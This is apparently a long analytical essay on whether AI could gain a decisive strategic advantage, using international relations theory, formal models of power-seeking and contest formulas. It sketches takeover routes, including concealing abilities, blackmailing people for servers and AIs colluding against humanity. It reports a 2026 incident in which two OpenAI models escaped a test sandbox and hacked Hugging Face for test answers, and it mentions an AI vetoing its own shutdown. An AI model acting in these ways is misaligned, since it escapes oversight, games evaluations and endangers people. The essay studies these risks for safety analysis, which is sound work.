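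How much an AI would take depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. An AI whose goal is to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for extra resources. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more resources, and it might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Enough systems with narrow goals could still do serious harm together, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field although each insect eats little. But large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more plausible if some powerful systems have broad goals.

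The repaired argument therefore needs several empirical claims. Some AI systems must have broad goals that people can't adequately control, and must be far more capable than humans at relevant tasks. They must also either gain from ruling people and find force the best way to do it, or take resources in ways that leave people without enough. In April 2024, Bales judged the existing arguments for such claims to be speculative. The evidence that AI will surpass people at relevant tasks is now much stronger, but faster progress in AI does not settle whether its goals will be broad or whether cooperation would serve it better than force.

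*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) avoids the slide that Bales identifies. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, which covers both power-to and power-over. Their definition of extreme concentration treats gaining power, disempowering a majority and entrenching the result as separate conditions. A company that used AI to cure every disease could meet the first condition without meeting the others.

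The mistake is also easy to make in arguments about DSAs. Complete world domination is power over everyone, so anyone who grants that an AI has a DSA has already granted that it could control humanity. The mistake comes earlier, when a writer infers the DSA from evidence that the AI can invent, research and plan. Such evidence supports a claim about power-to, and the writer still has to explain how the AI would convert that power into control.

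### Why the strongest state may not dominate

International relations scholars distinguish between being the strongest state and being in control. A unipolar system has one great power and no rival of comparable strength. The usual example is the period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when no country came close to matching the United States. Hegemony goes further, because a hegemon also sets the rules and gets other states to follow them, often by making sure they benefit. A state can be the only great power and still have little success as a hegemon.

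Weaker states can form a coalition to balance against a stronger one. Suppose one country has 40% of the world's military strength and no other country has more than 10%. It is at least four times as strong as any other country, but the others together have 60%. European states combined in this way to defeat Napoleon. Coalitions are hard to organise, however, because each member would rather let the others do the fighting. Some states also "bandwagon", or join the stronger side. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, scholars disagreed about which of these responses the United States would face.

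Nuclear deterrence protects even a state that has no allies. In the crisis over West Berlin, it also limited what the United States could credibly threaten. The city lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger Soviet-bloc forces, and from late 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened its Western status. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a memo that the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling sent to President Kennedy in 1961. Schelling assumed that an early threat of all-out nuclear attack would not be credible enough to deter a move against the city. He proposed using nuclear weapons, if at all, to raise the risk for both sides until the Soviet leaders backed down. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, thought the plan could escalate. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would answer with twelve, until one side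 decided it was better to strike first with everything.

The United States could have destroyed much of the Soviet Union, but it struggled to make a believable threat to do so over West Berlin.

Dependence on others also limits a country's power. During the 1973 oil embargo, Arab states with far weaker armed forces affected American foreign policy because the United States and its allies needed their oil. Baldwin argues that the right measure of a country's dependence on an import is what it would have to give up to go without it. By this measure, a country that buys a lot of foreign oil but could easily do without it does not depend on it.

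### How AI might change the power of states

AI could weaken all these limits on a leading state, or leave most of them in place. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* forecasts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leading state could cripple much of an adversary's armed forces by hacking, and it would have robot armies and perhaps impenetrable missile defences. Its economy might also grow by tens of percent a year, leaving other economies far behind. On this forecast, one state would become stronger than any coalition.

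CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about the United States and China. It holds that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to perform valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS, a Washington think tank, names five ways in which AGI might shift power between the two countries:

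1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
2. influence over what people around the world see and read;
3. new military capabilities;
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
5. political effects that follow from the other changes.

Growth gives a state more power-to, though others may share the gains through cheaper goods. Military capability bears more directly on power-over. Influence over information resembles the agenda control and shaping of desires that Bachrach, Baratz and Lukes described. Loss of control could weaken the leading state, since an AI that its government could not direct would add nothing to that government's power. CNAS also worries about social cohesion, and a country where many workers lost their jobs might be too divided to use its new strength abroad.

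A lead may be hard to recognise as well as hard to use. CNAS considers a phase in which only one of the two states has AGI, but warns that such phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unseen. It recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. If both sides prepare this way, any monopoly will probably end sooner than its holder expects.

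OpenAI notes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often done more than specific weapons to shift the balance of power. The marine chronometer, a clock that let navigators find their longitude at sea, came from commercial shipping and later transformed naval warfare. Steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies. But these changes took decades, which gave other countries time to copy them. If AI compresses decades of change into a few years, these cases are a weaker guide to how long a lead would last.

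A national lead may also not belong entirely to the state. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, points out that private laboratories hold the ability to build the best models and much of the understanding of those models' strengths and weaknesses. A president who orders a company to use its AI against a rival country needs the company's cooperation or a way to compel it.

### Which limits would bind an AI

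A misaligned AI would face some of the same limits as a leading state, but they would bind it to different degrees.

Governments could form a balancing coalition against an AI, and they would have a stronger common interest in stopping it than they usually have in stopping one another. Timing would be difficult because states balance against armies and fleets they can see, whereas an AI might conceal its abilities or look like an ordinary commercial product until it was ready to act. It could also offer each government a separate bargain. Many states already distrust each other, so a promise of help against a neighbour might be enough to keep a coalition from forming in time.

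Deterrence works only if the AI has something to lose that people can credibly threaten. An AI that depends on large data centres is a good target, at least if it cares about surviving or about what it could achieve by surviving. Bales suggests that if humans had weapons destructive enough, and could still use them after an attack, even a purely selfish AI might decide that the Earth's resources were not worth the risk. But a threat to wreck the world's computing and power systems would have the same weakness as the American threat over Berlin. Governments might carry it out to prevent extinction, but probably not because an AI had taken over one more bank or ministry, so an AI that advanced in small steps might never give them sufficient reason to act.

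The need for other people's cooperation is the limit on power most likely to disappear. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. Ordinary people have had some influence too, because rulers needed their labour and military service. Loyal AI systems could take over these roles for a human leader, and an AI acting for itself could use copies of itself. But until it had enough robots, it would depend on people to build and maintain its hardware, so it might be more vulnerable to a strike by electricians than to a hostile vote in the United Nations.

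Domestic opinion would restrain an AI least of all. A democracy fighting a long war abroad has to answer to voters who are tired of the casualties, and even a dictator has to worry about unrest at home. An AI has no electorate, and it might regard losing a thousand copies of itself as only a loss of resources.

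## Absolute and relative power

"Absolute power" can mean power measured by what an agent can bring about, without comparison to anyone else's power, or it can mean power without limit. For example, we can measure an AI's power to diagnose rare diseases without mentioning any other system, but if it can diagnose only nine in ten, that power is limited. From here on, "absolute" is used only in the first sense, and "unlimited power" means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

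Relative power is an agent's power compared with that of its potential opponents. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is relative because it depends on the opponent, but the test scores people often cite as evidence for a coming DSA are absolute.

### Power as a set of reachable lotteries

Tarsney (2025) formalizes the absolute measure in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* There is a finite list of at least three possible outcomes. An agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of its choices and the chance events that may follow them. Each strategy for getting through the tree produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome on the list. The agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from.

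Suppose a valley might get a dam, a farm or a park, and a company can raise the chance of a dam to 60% at most. The company then buys the local newspaper and can raise that chance to 80%, while keeping access to every lottery, or set of odds over the three outcomes, that it could reach before. It has gained power by inclusion, the simplest of Tarsney's definitions. Under this definition, situation t gives more power than situation s when L(s), the set of lotteries available in s, is a proper subset of L(t). A stricter definition requires L(s) to lie in the interior of L(t), so that the agent can push the odds a little further in every direction. Money, energy and computing power come closest to meeting this stricter definition, because they help with almost any aim.

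Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and allows every pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. The agent then maximises its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Given two situations, it is more likely to choose the one with the larger set of available lotteries, and it does so with probability 1 if the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger. Survival is a special case, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have obtained while alive by doing nothing.

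One might object that this makes the usefulness of power true by definition. Tarsney quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow and replies that the results also show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. A more serious limitation, which Tarsney concedes, is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of possibilities contains the other and the theorems about inclusion don't apply.

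Tarsney also tries looser definitions, which ignore which outcomes the agent can influence and consider only how widely it can influence them. These rank more pairs of situations, but many remain unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

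- A veto lets the agent rule out any one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- A boost lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the others then has 1/6.

Neither the veto nor the boost is more powerful for every agent. An agent that is easy to please considers three of the outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0), so its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. An agent that is hard to please considers one outcome perfect and the other three worthless, so its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost.

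The same split could arise between AI systems. An AI whose goals would be met in nearly any future where it kept running would mainly want the power to veto its own shutdown. An AI that wanted the whole solar system turned into paperclips would need to bring about a very unusual future, and a veto would hardly help. Both would be seeking power, but only the second would have an obvious use for world domination.

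### Why nearly unlimited power attracts almost any agent

The difficulty of ranking power disappears at the top of the scale. An agent with unlimited power can reach every lottery, so no other position could serve its goals better, whatever they are. Tarsney calls this "absolute power" and thinks it very unlikely in practice and arguably impossible. But expected utility changes smoothly as the set of lotteries changes, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well off. Most goal-directed agents would therefore find such a position tempting. The exceptions are those that already expect to get most of what they want and those for which the downsides of the attempt would be too great.

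In a world where many parties check one another, even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to unlimited power, and trying for it is dangerous. Tarsney notes that in such a world, the general usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what an AI will do. The standard argument for AI takeover has two premises: that some AI could take over, and that an AI would have goals that a takeover would serve. The second is therefore much easier to support if the first is true.

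A person can have unlimited power in this sense without dominating anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any of the others proposed. Each friend can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have unlimited power at once. People cannot all have unlimited power when they want different things and won't give way.

The pizza case also shows that other people can affect an agent's measured power even when the measure doesn't compare the agent with them. If one friend becomes stubborn, the rest lose options, although their own abilities haven't changed. Similarly, if a government installs better defences, an AI that tried to seize its ministries would be less likely to succeed, but the AI would be no less likely to prove a theorem. We could therefore define a DSA in Tarsney's terms as the ability to make it highly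 probable that the agent rules the world. That probability would implicitly depend on everyone else's strength.

### Relative gains

International relations scholars have long argued about whether states pursue absolute or relative gains. Liberal institutionalists hold that states will cooperate when it leaves them better off, and that international institutions can help them do so. Realists reply that a state also has to consider whether its partner is gaining more. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* took the realist side and argued that liberals had misunderstood how anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, makes states unwilling to cooperate.

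Some goods don't allow absolute gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's critique of the debate, compares bargaining between states to dividing a dollar, where a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border. Goodwill followed, but India still had less territory than it wanted. Control over a country's laws works the same way, because an AI can't acquire the final say unless someone else gives it up. Wealth is different because people could grow richer even as their share of the economy fell.

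The critique also draws on the political scientist Robert Powell, who thought both camps had confused a cause with an effect. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are. The usual teaching example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each side loses 1 per round when both cooperate and 5 when both defect, then over three rounds each loses 3 or 15, so both do better by continuing to cooperate. But there are no later rounds if one side can eliminate the other in the first. A government that expects AI to bring a DSA is in that position, so it has reason to worry about a rival's gains even if it only wants growth and better medicine for itself.

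Duncan Snidal argued that worries about relative gains generally weaken as the number of states rises, but Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, objects that the existing analysis depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. If Snidal is right, the worry should be strongest in a race between only two powers. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that an arms race can leave both countries worse off in absolute terms while one of them gains relative power.

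### Gross and net resources

Comparing the power of two parties depends on which resources are counted. In his 2018 article *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that the usual indicators, such as gross domestic product (GDP) and military spending, measure gross resources. They don't subtract what a country has to spend on producing its output, feeding and policing its people, and protecting itself. Only the net resources that remain can be used against others. Populous, poor countries therefore look stronger by these measures than they are. China had a huge economy in the nineteenth century, but Britain, with far fewer people, repeatedly defeated it.

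Beckley's rough proxy for net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. For example, a country of 100 million people with a GDP of $1 trillion has a GDP 25% higher than a country of 20 million people with a GDP of $800 billion. But its GDP per person is only $10,000, against $40,000 in the smaller country, so the smaller country is more than three times as strong on Beckley's measure. Scholars still dispute how to measure national power, and Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) debated Beckley's article in *Correspondence*.

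The distinction also applies to AI companies. Suppose that, of the million copies in our test case, 700,000 serve the customers whose fees pay for the electricity, and 200,000 guard the company's systems against intruders. Only 100,000 are free for anything else. A rival with 300,000 copies and a government that pays its bills might have 150,000 free. A misaligned AI also has overheads, because copies that neglected their assigned work would attract attention. Until it acts openly, its net resources may be a small fraction of the company's computing power.

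### Ratios and differences

Even once we agree on what to count, we can measure relative power as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose two countries with economies of 100 and 50 sign a trade agreement that adds 30 to each. The difference between them is still 50, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.6. Whether the larger country has lost relative power depends on which measure matters in a conflict.

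Economists who study conflict describe this choice with contest success functions, formulas that turn the forces on each side into a probability of winning. The result can also stand for each side's share of the prize. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two main families. If A and B are the forces that the two sides commit, the ratio form gives the first side's chance as

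p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The parameter m sets how decisive superior force is. A side with twice its opponent's forces wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2, and 99.9% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the combat equations of the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which the larger force always wins.

The difference form depends on how many more units one side has:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A−B))

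Hirshleifer's version multiplies the difference by a constant, k, which is similar in role to m. Here k is 1. The table applies both formulas to a contest that begins with forces of 2 and 1.

| Forces | A | B | Ratio form (m = 2) | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Both sides double | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Both sides add one | 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
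| Only B grows | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both sides double, the leader's chance of winning stays the same in the ratio form and rises in the difference form. When both add the same amount, the leader's chance falls in the ratio form and stays the same in the difference form. Two analysts using different forms could therefore agree on all the figures for A and B and still disagree about whether the leader was pulling away.

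The formulas suit different kinds of conflict. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an idealised battle, on uniform ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. Under this form, a side that commits no forces loses everything to an opponent that commits any. The difference form fits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who become tired or distracted. With forces of 2 and 0, the unarmed side still has a 12% chance of winning, or keeps 12% of the prize, because the victor has to find the spoils before taking them. Surrender can therefore make sense under the difference form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a side that values the prize at 100 commits no forces against a side that values it at 400, and keeps about 7%.

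Conflicts involving advanced AI would offer plenty of hiding places. States have submarines, and an AI might have copies of itself on stolen servers. This favours the difference form, but luck could favour either form. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, explains that the difference form follows if chance adds to or subtracts from each side's effort, and the ratio form if chance multiplies it. Luck of a fixed size matters less as both armies grow, which is why doubling both helps the leader in the difference form. But luck can also multiply effort, as when a bad plan wastes half an army, whatever its size. Copies of one AI could all share a flaw that let an opponent disable most of them together, and running more copies would not protect a company from that kind of bad luck.

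Hwang found no consensus on which of the two forms is more realistic, and proposed a formula that has both as limiting cases. Hwang fitted the competing formulas to data from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, which are only indirect evidence about a struggle between AI systems. Both forms also put each side's strength on a single scale, a simplification that Dahl and Baldwin warned against.

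### A capability level or a lead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise the related question of when a DSA would arrive. They number successive levels of AI capability CL-1, CL-2 and so on. They suggest that people who want their country to race seem to imagine a level, CL-N, at which AI gives its owner a DSA over anyone with weaker AI, including AI at CL-(N−1). We can call this the level view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find another view, which we can call the lead view, at least as plausible. On this view, no single step is decisive, and an actor would need a large lead, such as CL-30 when its competitors have CL-15.

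The level view is still about relative power, since two rivals that have both reached CL-N can't dominate each other. It differs from the lead view in how small a gap can be enough to dominate.

Disarming a nuclear rival may involve a threshold of this kind, since a single missile submarine left unfound could still retaliate. But the rival's AI, only one level behind, would be designing quieter submarines and better decoys. The level needed to find every submarine would therefore rise as the rival advanced, rather than stay at a fixed CL-N. The level view is most convincing where the defender's AI can do little to help, for instance because new defences would take years to build.

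If the lead view is right, a DSA depends on getting far ahead and staying there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect this to be hard. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, so that followers need less of them than the leader to make the same progress. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would withstand a determined attack by a major state. A state that expected to be dominated might also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. They accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI may improve its developers' defences too. Theft also closes only part of the gap, because a thief with fewer chips would run fewer copies of the model.

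Mateusz gives North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, as an example of a technological lead that has not been enough for dominance. Its few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. Modern states are thousands of years ahead in technology, but they have not been able to impose their will there without doing morally unacceptable harm. This is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have little to gain from the island. It is even weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, which might not care about doing such harm.

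The obvious reply to the lead view is that an intelligence explosion could turn a short head start into an enormous gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an explosion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have a DSA. That is a good answer to a government that hopes to win a race, but it offers no reassurance about AI takeover, because the AI that escaped control might have the DSA instead.

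Doubts about a DSA also change the incentives to race, though by less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. Their initial prisoner's dilemma gives a country 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. To reflect the dangers of a race and the uncertainty of a DSA, they lower the score for racing alone to 3 and the score when both race to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with the new scores, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further argument that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

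### The million-copy case six months later

Suppose that six months pass in the million-copy case, and the two rival companies reach the level that the leader had at the beginning.

On the level view, whether the leader had a DSA at the beginning depends on whether that level was CL-N. If it was, the leader had a DSA on the first day and lost it six months later when the rivals caught up, unless by then it had stopped them or reached some further decisive level. If the level was not CL-N, the leader didn't have a DSA at the beginning, however impressive its AI was.

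On the lead view, we also need to know how far the leader has advanced. Suppose the leader began with a strength of 2, and its rivals, treated as a single opponent, began at 1 and are now at 2. If the leader has doubled its strength to 4, its chance of winning is unchanged in the ratio form and has risen from 0.73 to 0.88 in the difference form. If it has added one unit and is at 3, its chance has fallen to 0.69 in the ratio form and stayed at 0.73 in the difference form. If it has not advanced, the contest is even. The leader is still exactly six months ahead in the first two cases.

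A lead measured in months is a poor guide to relative power unless we also know the pace of progress. At one capability level a month, a six-month lead is six levels. It would equal the 15-level gap in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example only if the leader advanced two and a half levels a month. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, a six-month lead covers as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

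The leader's AI can now do many things that it couldn't do six months earlier, such as designing better drugs. But if it has only gone from 2 to 3, its chance of defeating the rivals has dropped from 0.80 to 0.69 in the ratio form. In Tarsney's terms, it has gained some lotteries and lost others, so neither position offers every lottery that the other does. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would probably prefer the new position, while one that needed the whole world's resources might have been better placed before. Capability tests on the two dates would show the improvement but not the lower chance of defeating the rivals.

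## Advantage over whom: unaided humanity, humanity with weaker AI, or rival AI

So far, the opponents in the million-copy case have been two rival companies. Most writers on AI takeover have a larger opponent in mind, humanity as a whole, but they disagree about the tools and allies it would have. The baseline opponent is the party over whom someone claims an advantage, with the tools and allies it is assumed to have. Three baselines are common, and each turns the first premise of the takeover argument, that some AI will be able to take over, into a different claim:

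- **Unaided humanity** has its present armies, governments and ordinary software, but no AI that makes much difference. The premise becomes that some AI could defeat everyone on Earth if they had to fight without AI.
- **Humanity with weaker AI** also has AI systems somewhat less capable than the attacker. The premise becomes that some AI could defeat people who use the next-best systems against it.
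- **Rival AI** consists of systems about as strong as the attacker, with goals of their own. The premise becomes that one AI could defeat all the others, as well as any people who got in its way.

### Humanity without AI

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, compares AI systems with all of humanity. By "defeat" he meant that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why they would want to and asked only what would happen if they tried together. Bostrom's argument relied on superintelligence, but Karnofsky argued that AI systems might defeat humanity through numbers even if none was much cleverer than a person.

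Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run a single copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

It could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The million copies in our test case equal 0.02% of the world's working-age population. The 300 million copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

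People could respond by switching off the servers, which Karnofsky thought would make a takeover harder but not prevent it. The AI systems might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or pretend to still be doing a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. From a few safe sites, they could earn money, design weapons and recruit more people. Much of this sketch depends on nobody noticing in time.

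There are two good reasons to use unaided humanity as the baseline. First, very few things could end civilisation even if they tried, so an AI that could defeat unaided humanity would already be cause for alarm. Second, if developers can't tell whether their best AI would attack them, they may not be able to tell whether the AI guarding them would help, so a cautious planner might count only on defences that don't depend on AI.

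The obvious objection is that no AI will ever face unaided humanity, because companies and governments will have AI too. Karnofsky considered a version of this objection, that many parties with AI would balance one another, and replied that the balance would not help if the AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. In his view, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. People in his scenario have a great deal of AI, but it sides against them. His argument needs this extra premise, because otherwise the AI would face a stronger opponent than the one he describes.

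### Humanity with weaker AI

Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "human-level capability" is a moving target, and that advanced AI should be compared with people who have the best available AI and other tools. In Grace's example, an AI agent (a system that pursues goals by its own actions) that makes art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used an image generator. If people keep getting each new ability in the form of a tool, agents may never have an overwhelming lead at the tasks that matter.

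Grace also doubted that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which one slightly superhuman machine quickly invents decisive weapons. It is much weaker against the million-copy case, since a million expert copies would outnumber the project's workforce ten to one.

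Agents still have some advantages over people who use tools. Some abilities might have no equivalent tool. An agent also has access to its final goal at every step, whereas a tool that carries out one part of a plan doesn't. And using one's own ability is quicker than operating a tool. Grace compared this speed advantage to mental arithmetic, which helps people shop for groceries but hardly helps with a large financial decision, when it is worth getting out a calculator.

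Grace concluded that agents would keep a substantial advantage in brief, fast tasks, including responses to rapidly changing strategic situations. This is a large concession to the takeover argument. People with good tools might match an AI over years of weapons research but lose to it in an attack lasting an afternoon, because they would have to read their tools' output, agree on a response and pass on orders.

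The best reason to measure advantage against humanity with weaker AI is that an attacker would probably face exactly that. Unless progress is extremely sudden, people will have used slightly weaker systems for months before any AI can defeat the world. In a small example from July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment through a flaw they had found, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their tests. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

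The defenders used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM 5.2 was about as good at hacking as leading models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders with weaker AI therefore stopped stronger attackers, although the attackers had already reached some internal data and several passwords or other credentials. This is limited evidence for Grace's position, because the attackers wanted test answers, and an AI trying to take over would have had much more reason to hide and prepare.

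### When weaker AI counts

Weaker AI strengthens humanity only if it is reliable, deployed where people need it, ready in time, and does not help the attacker. If any of these conditions isn't met, people have to fight without AI, at least at that place and time.

Grace points out that people don't understand AI systems well enough to be sure of their values or to predict their behaviour, which makes even a system that works well less useful. For instance, a hospital might refuse to let an AI disconnect its computers during an attack because a false alarm could endanger patients. The hospital might then be no safer, even if the AI detected every intrusion.

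AI also has to be available to the people under attack. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after the guardrails on American commercial models hindered its defence, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Guardrails are rules and filters that stop a model from helping with hacking, but they can also hinder someone studying an attack in order to stop it. As a result, the company could not make full use of a stronger model for its defence.

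After the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that had stopped one attack could stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities, replies that this is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both could be right about different defenders. A company full of AI engineers can adopt a new defence quickly, but an attacker that wanted to cripple a country could target the hospital instead.

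Even a good defence may arrive too late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. By publishing the fixes, the developers had shown an attacker where to look before users were protected.

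The last condition is loyalty, and copies of the attacker are the least likely to meet it. If the leading company in the million-copy case sells its AI to banks and governments to guard their systems, those copies may have the same goals as the ones that attack. They would then make the attack easier, because they would already have the passwords. A model from another developer is a safer choice, though similar training might have given it similar goals. In Karnofsky's scenario, this condition fails nearly everywhere.

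The four conditions are also less likely to hold together than separately. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding at a given power station, all four would hold there only about 41% of the time. People need AI to work only at the sites whose loss would be fatal, but a capable attacker would look for any where it doesn't.

### Whether only AI can restrain AI

Carlsmith argues that people will probably build an AI agent so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can keep it from having a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligent hacker might be too fast for any human security team. People may need a second AI to supervise an AI assistant whose behaviour they can't follow, and a country attacked by an army of AI systems might need one of its own. If Carlsmith is right, unaided humanity would lose to such an agent, and the outcome would depend on which AI systems oppose it.

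Carlsmith thinks this claim is likely but not certain, and gives several exceptions:

- AI systems that are not agents may do some of the work. A program that searches code for flaws doesn't need goals of its own.
- Other technology may help, especially when people can check for themselves that it works. A switch that physically cuts a data centre's power is one example.
- Defence may be much easier than attack in some fields, so that people can hold out against a stronger opponent.
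- People can do some of the work themselves, and in more exotic scenarios so could enhanced humans, such as detailed computer copies of human brains.

These exceptions matter because defences that are not agents can't change sides, which is a reason to fund them. Masks and air filters work against an engineered virus whoever designed it, whereas an AI guarding a computer network works only while it remains capable and loyal.

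The exceptions probably won't cover everything, however. People can check a power switch, but they may not know when to use it if they can't tell what the AI in the data centre is doing. A code-searching program reports flaws, but someone then has to decide which to fix first, and during a fast attack an agent may have to make that decision. If people rely on agents to hold back other agents, they also risk the agents combining against them.

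### When the opponents are rival AI systems

An AI that can defeat humanity may still have to defeat other AI systems. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest with three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long a rival needs to prepare a defence, and lag is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's. The leader permanently disables the rival if

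attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the rivals in the million-copy case are 180 days behind and need 30 days to prepare a defence. The leader wins if its attack takes less than 210 days. The time the leading AI needs to rise to this level does not affect that limit, because in the model the rival needs just as long.

Attack time and lag are hard to predict, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let lag, attack time and defence time vary at random around an average. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, one AI almost always ends up in sole control. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, that happens about 0.3% of the time. A long lead therefore matters much less if attacks are slow, for instance because the attacker first has to build factories.

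Hacking may favour the attacker when both sides make little effort. Suppose a network has 100 equally hard-to-find flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one. There is only a 1 in 100 chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. Defence becomes promising when the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and AI might eventually make that feasible.

In the model, a rival can't begin to defend itself until it has reached the leader's level. This probably overstates the leader's advantage, because weaker systems can fix flaws and guard factories from the start. On the other hand, a finished defence in the model protects the rival completely. In practice, a rival that had secured its own servers might still be unable to protect the power stations that supplied them.

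The best reason to measure advantage against rival AI is that other AI systems would often be both able and motivated to resist. An AI that seeks the world's computing power for its own purposes threatens every other AI that seeks it. Rival systems are then like states that combine against a would-be conqueror, even if none of them cares about people.

Suppose two AI systems can each defeat humanity but not each other. Neither has a DSA if the other counts among its opponents, but their ability to resist each other might not protect humanity. They could divide the world between them or fight a war that ruins it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of conflict between AI systems.

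They still think people would probably be safer with several surviving systems than with one. If one AI in ten shares human values, a single ruling AI has a 10% chance of sharing them, whereas in a world with many AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, but this is plausible only if they have something to offer and the systems on their side are strong enough to bargain.

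People whose influence depended on a balance between two AI systems could lose it if one system won or the two settled their differences. The Iroquois Confederacy was in a similar position. It was weaker than the British and French empires, but it had considerable leverage while each wanted its support against the other. It lost much of that leverage when France gave up its mainland North American territories in 1763.

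### A baseline that moves

An AI that could have defeated the world of 2020 may not be able to defeat the world its developer releases it into. Spain's conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers. A much smaller force with modern weapons could probably have defeated the same empire, but it could not conquer Peru today, because Peru's army has modern weapons too. Similarly, an AI that could have broken into almost any computer in 2020 might fail when it is released because earlier AI systems have already repaired the flaws it needs.

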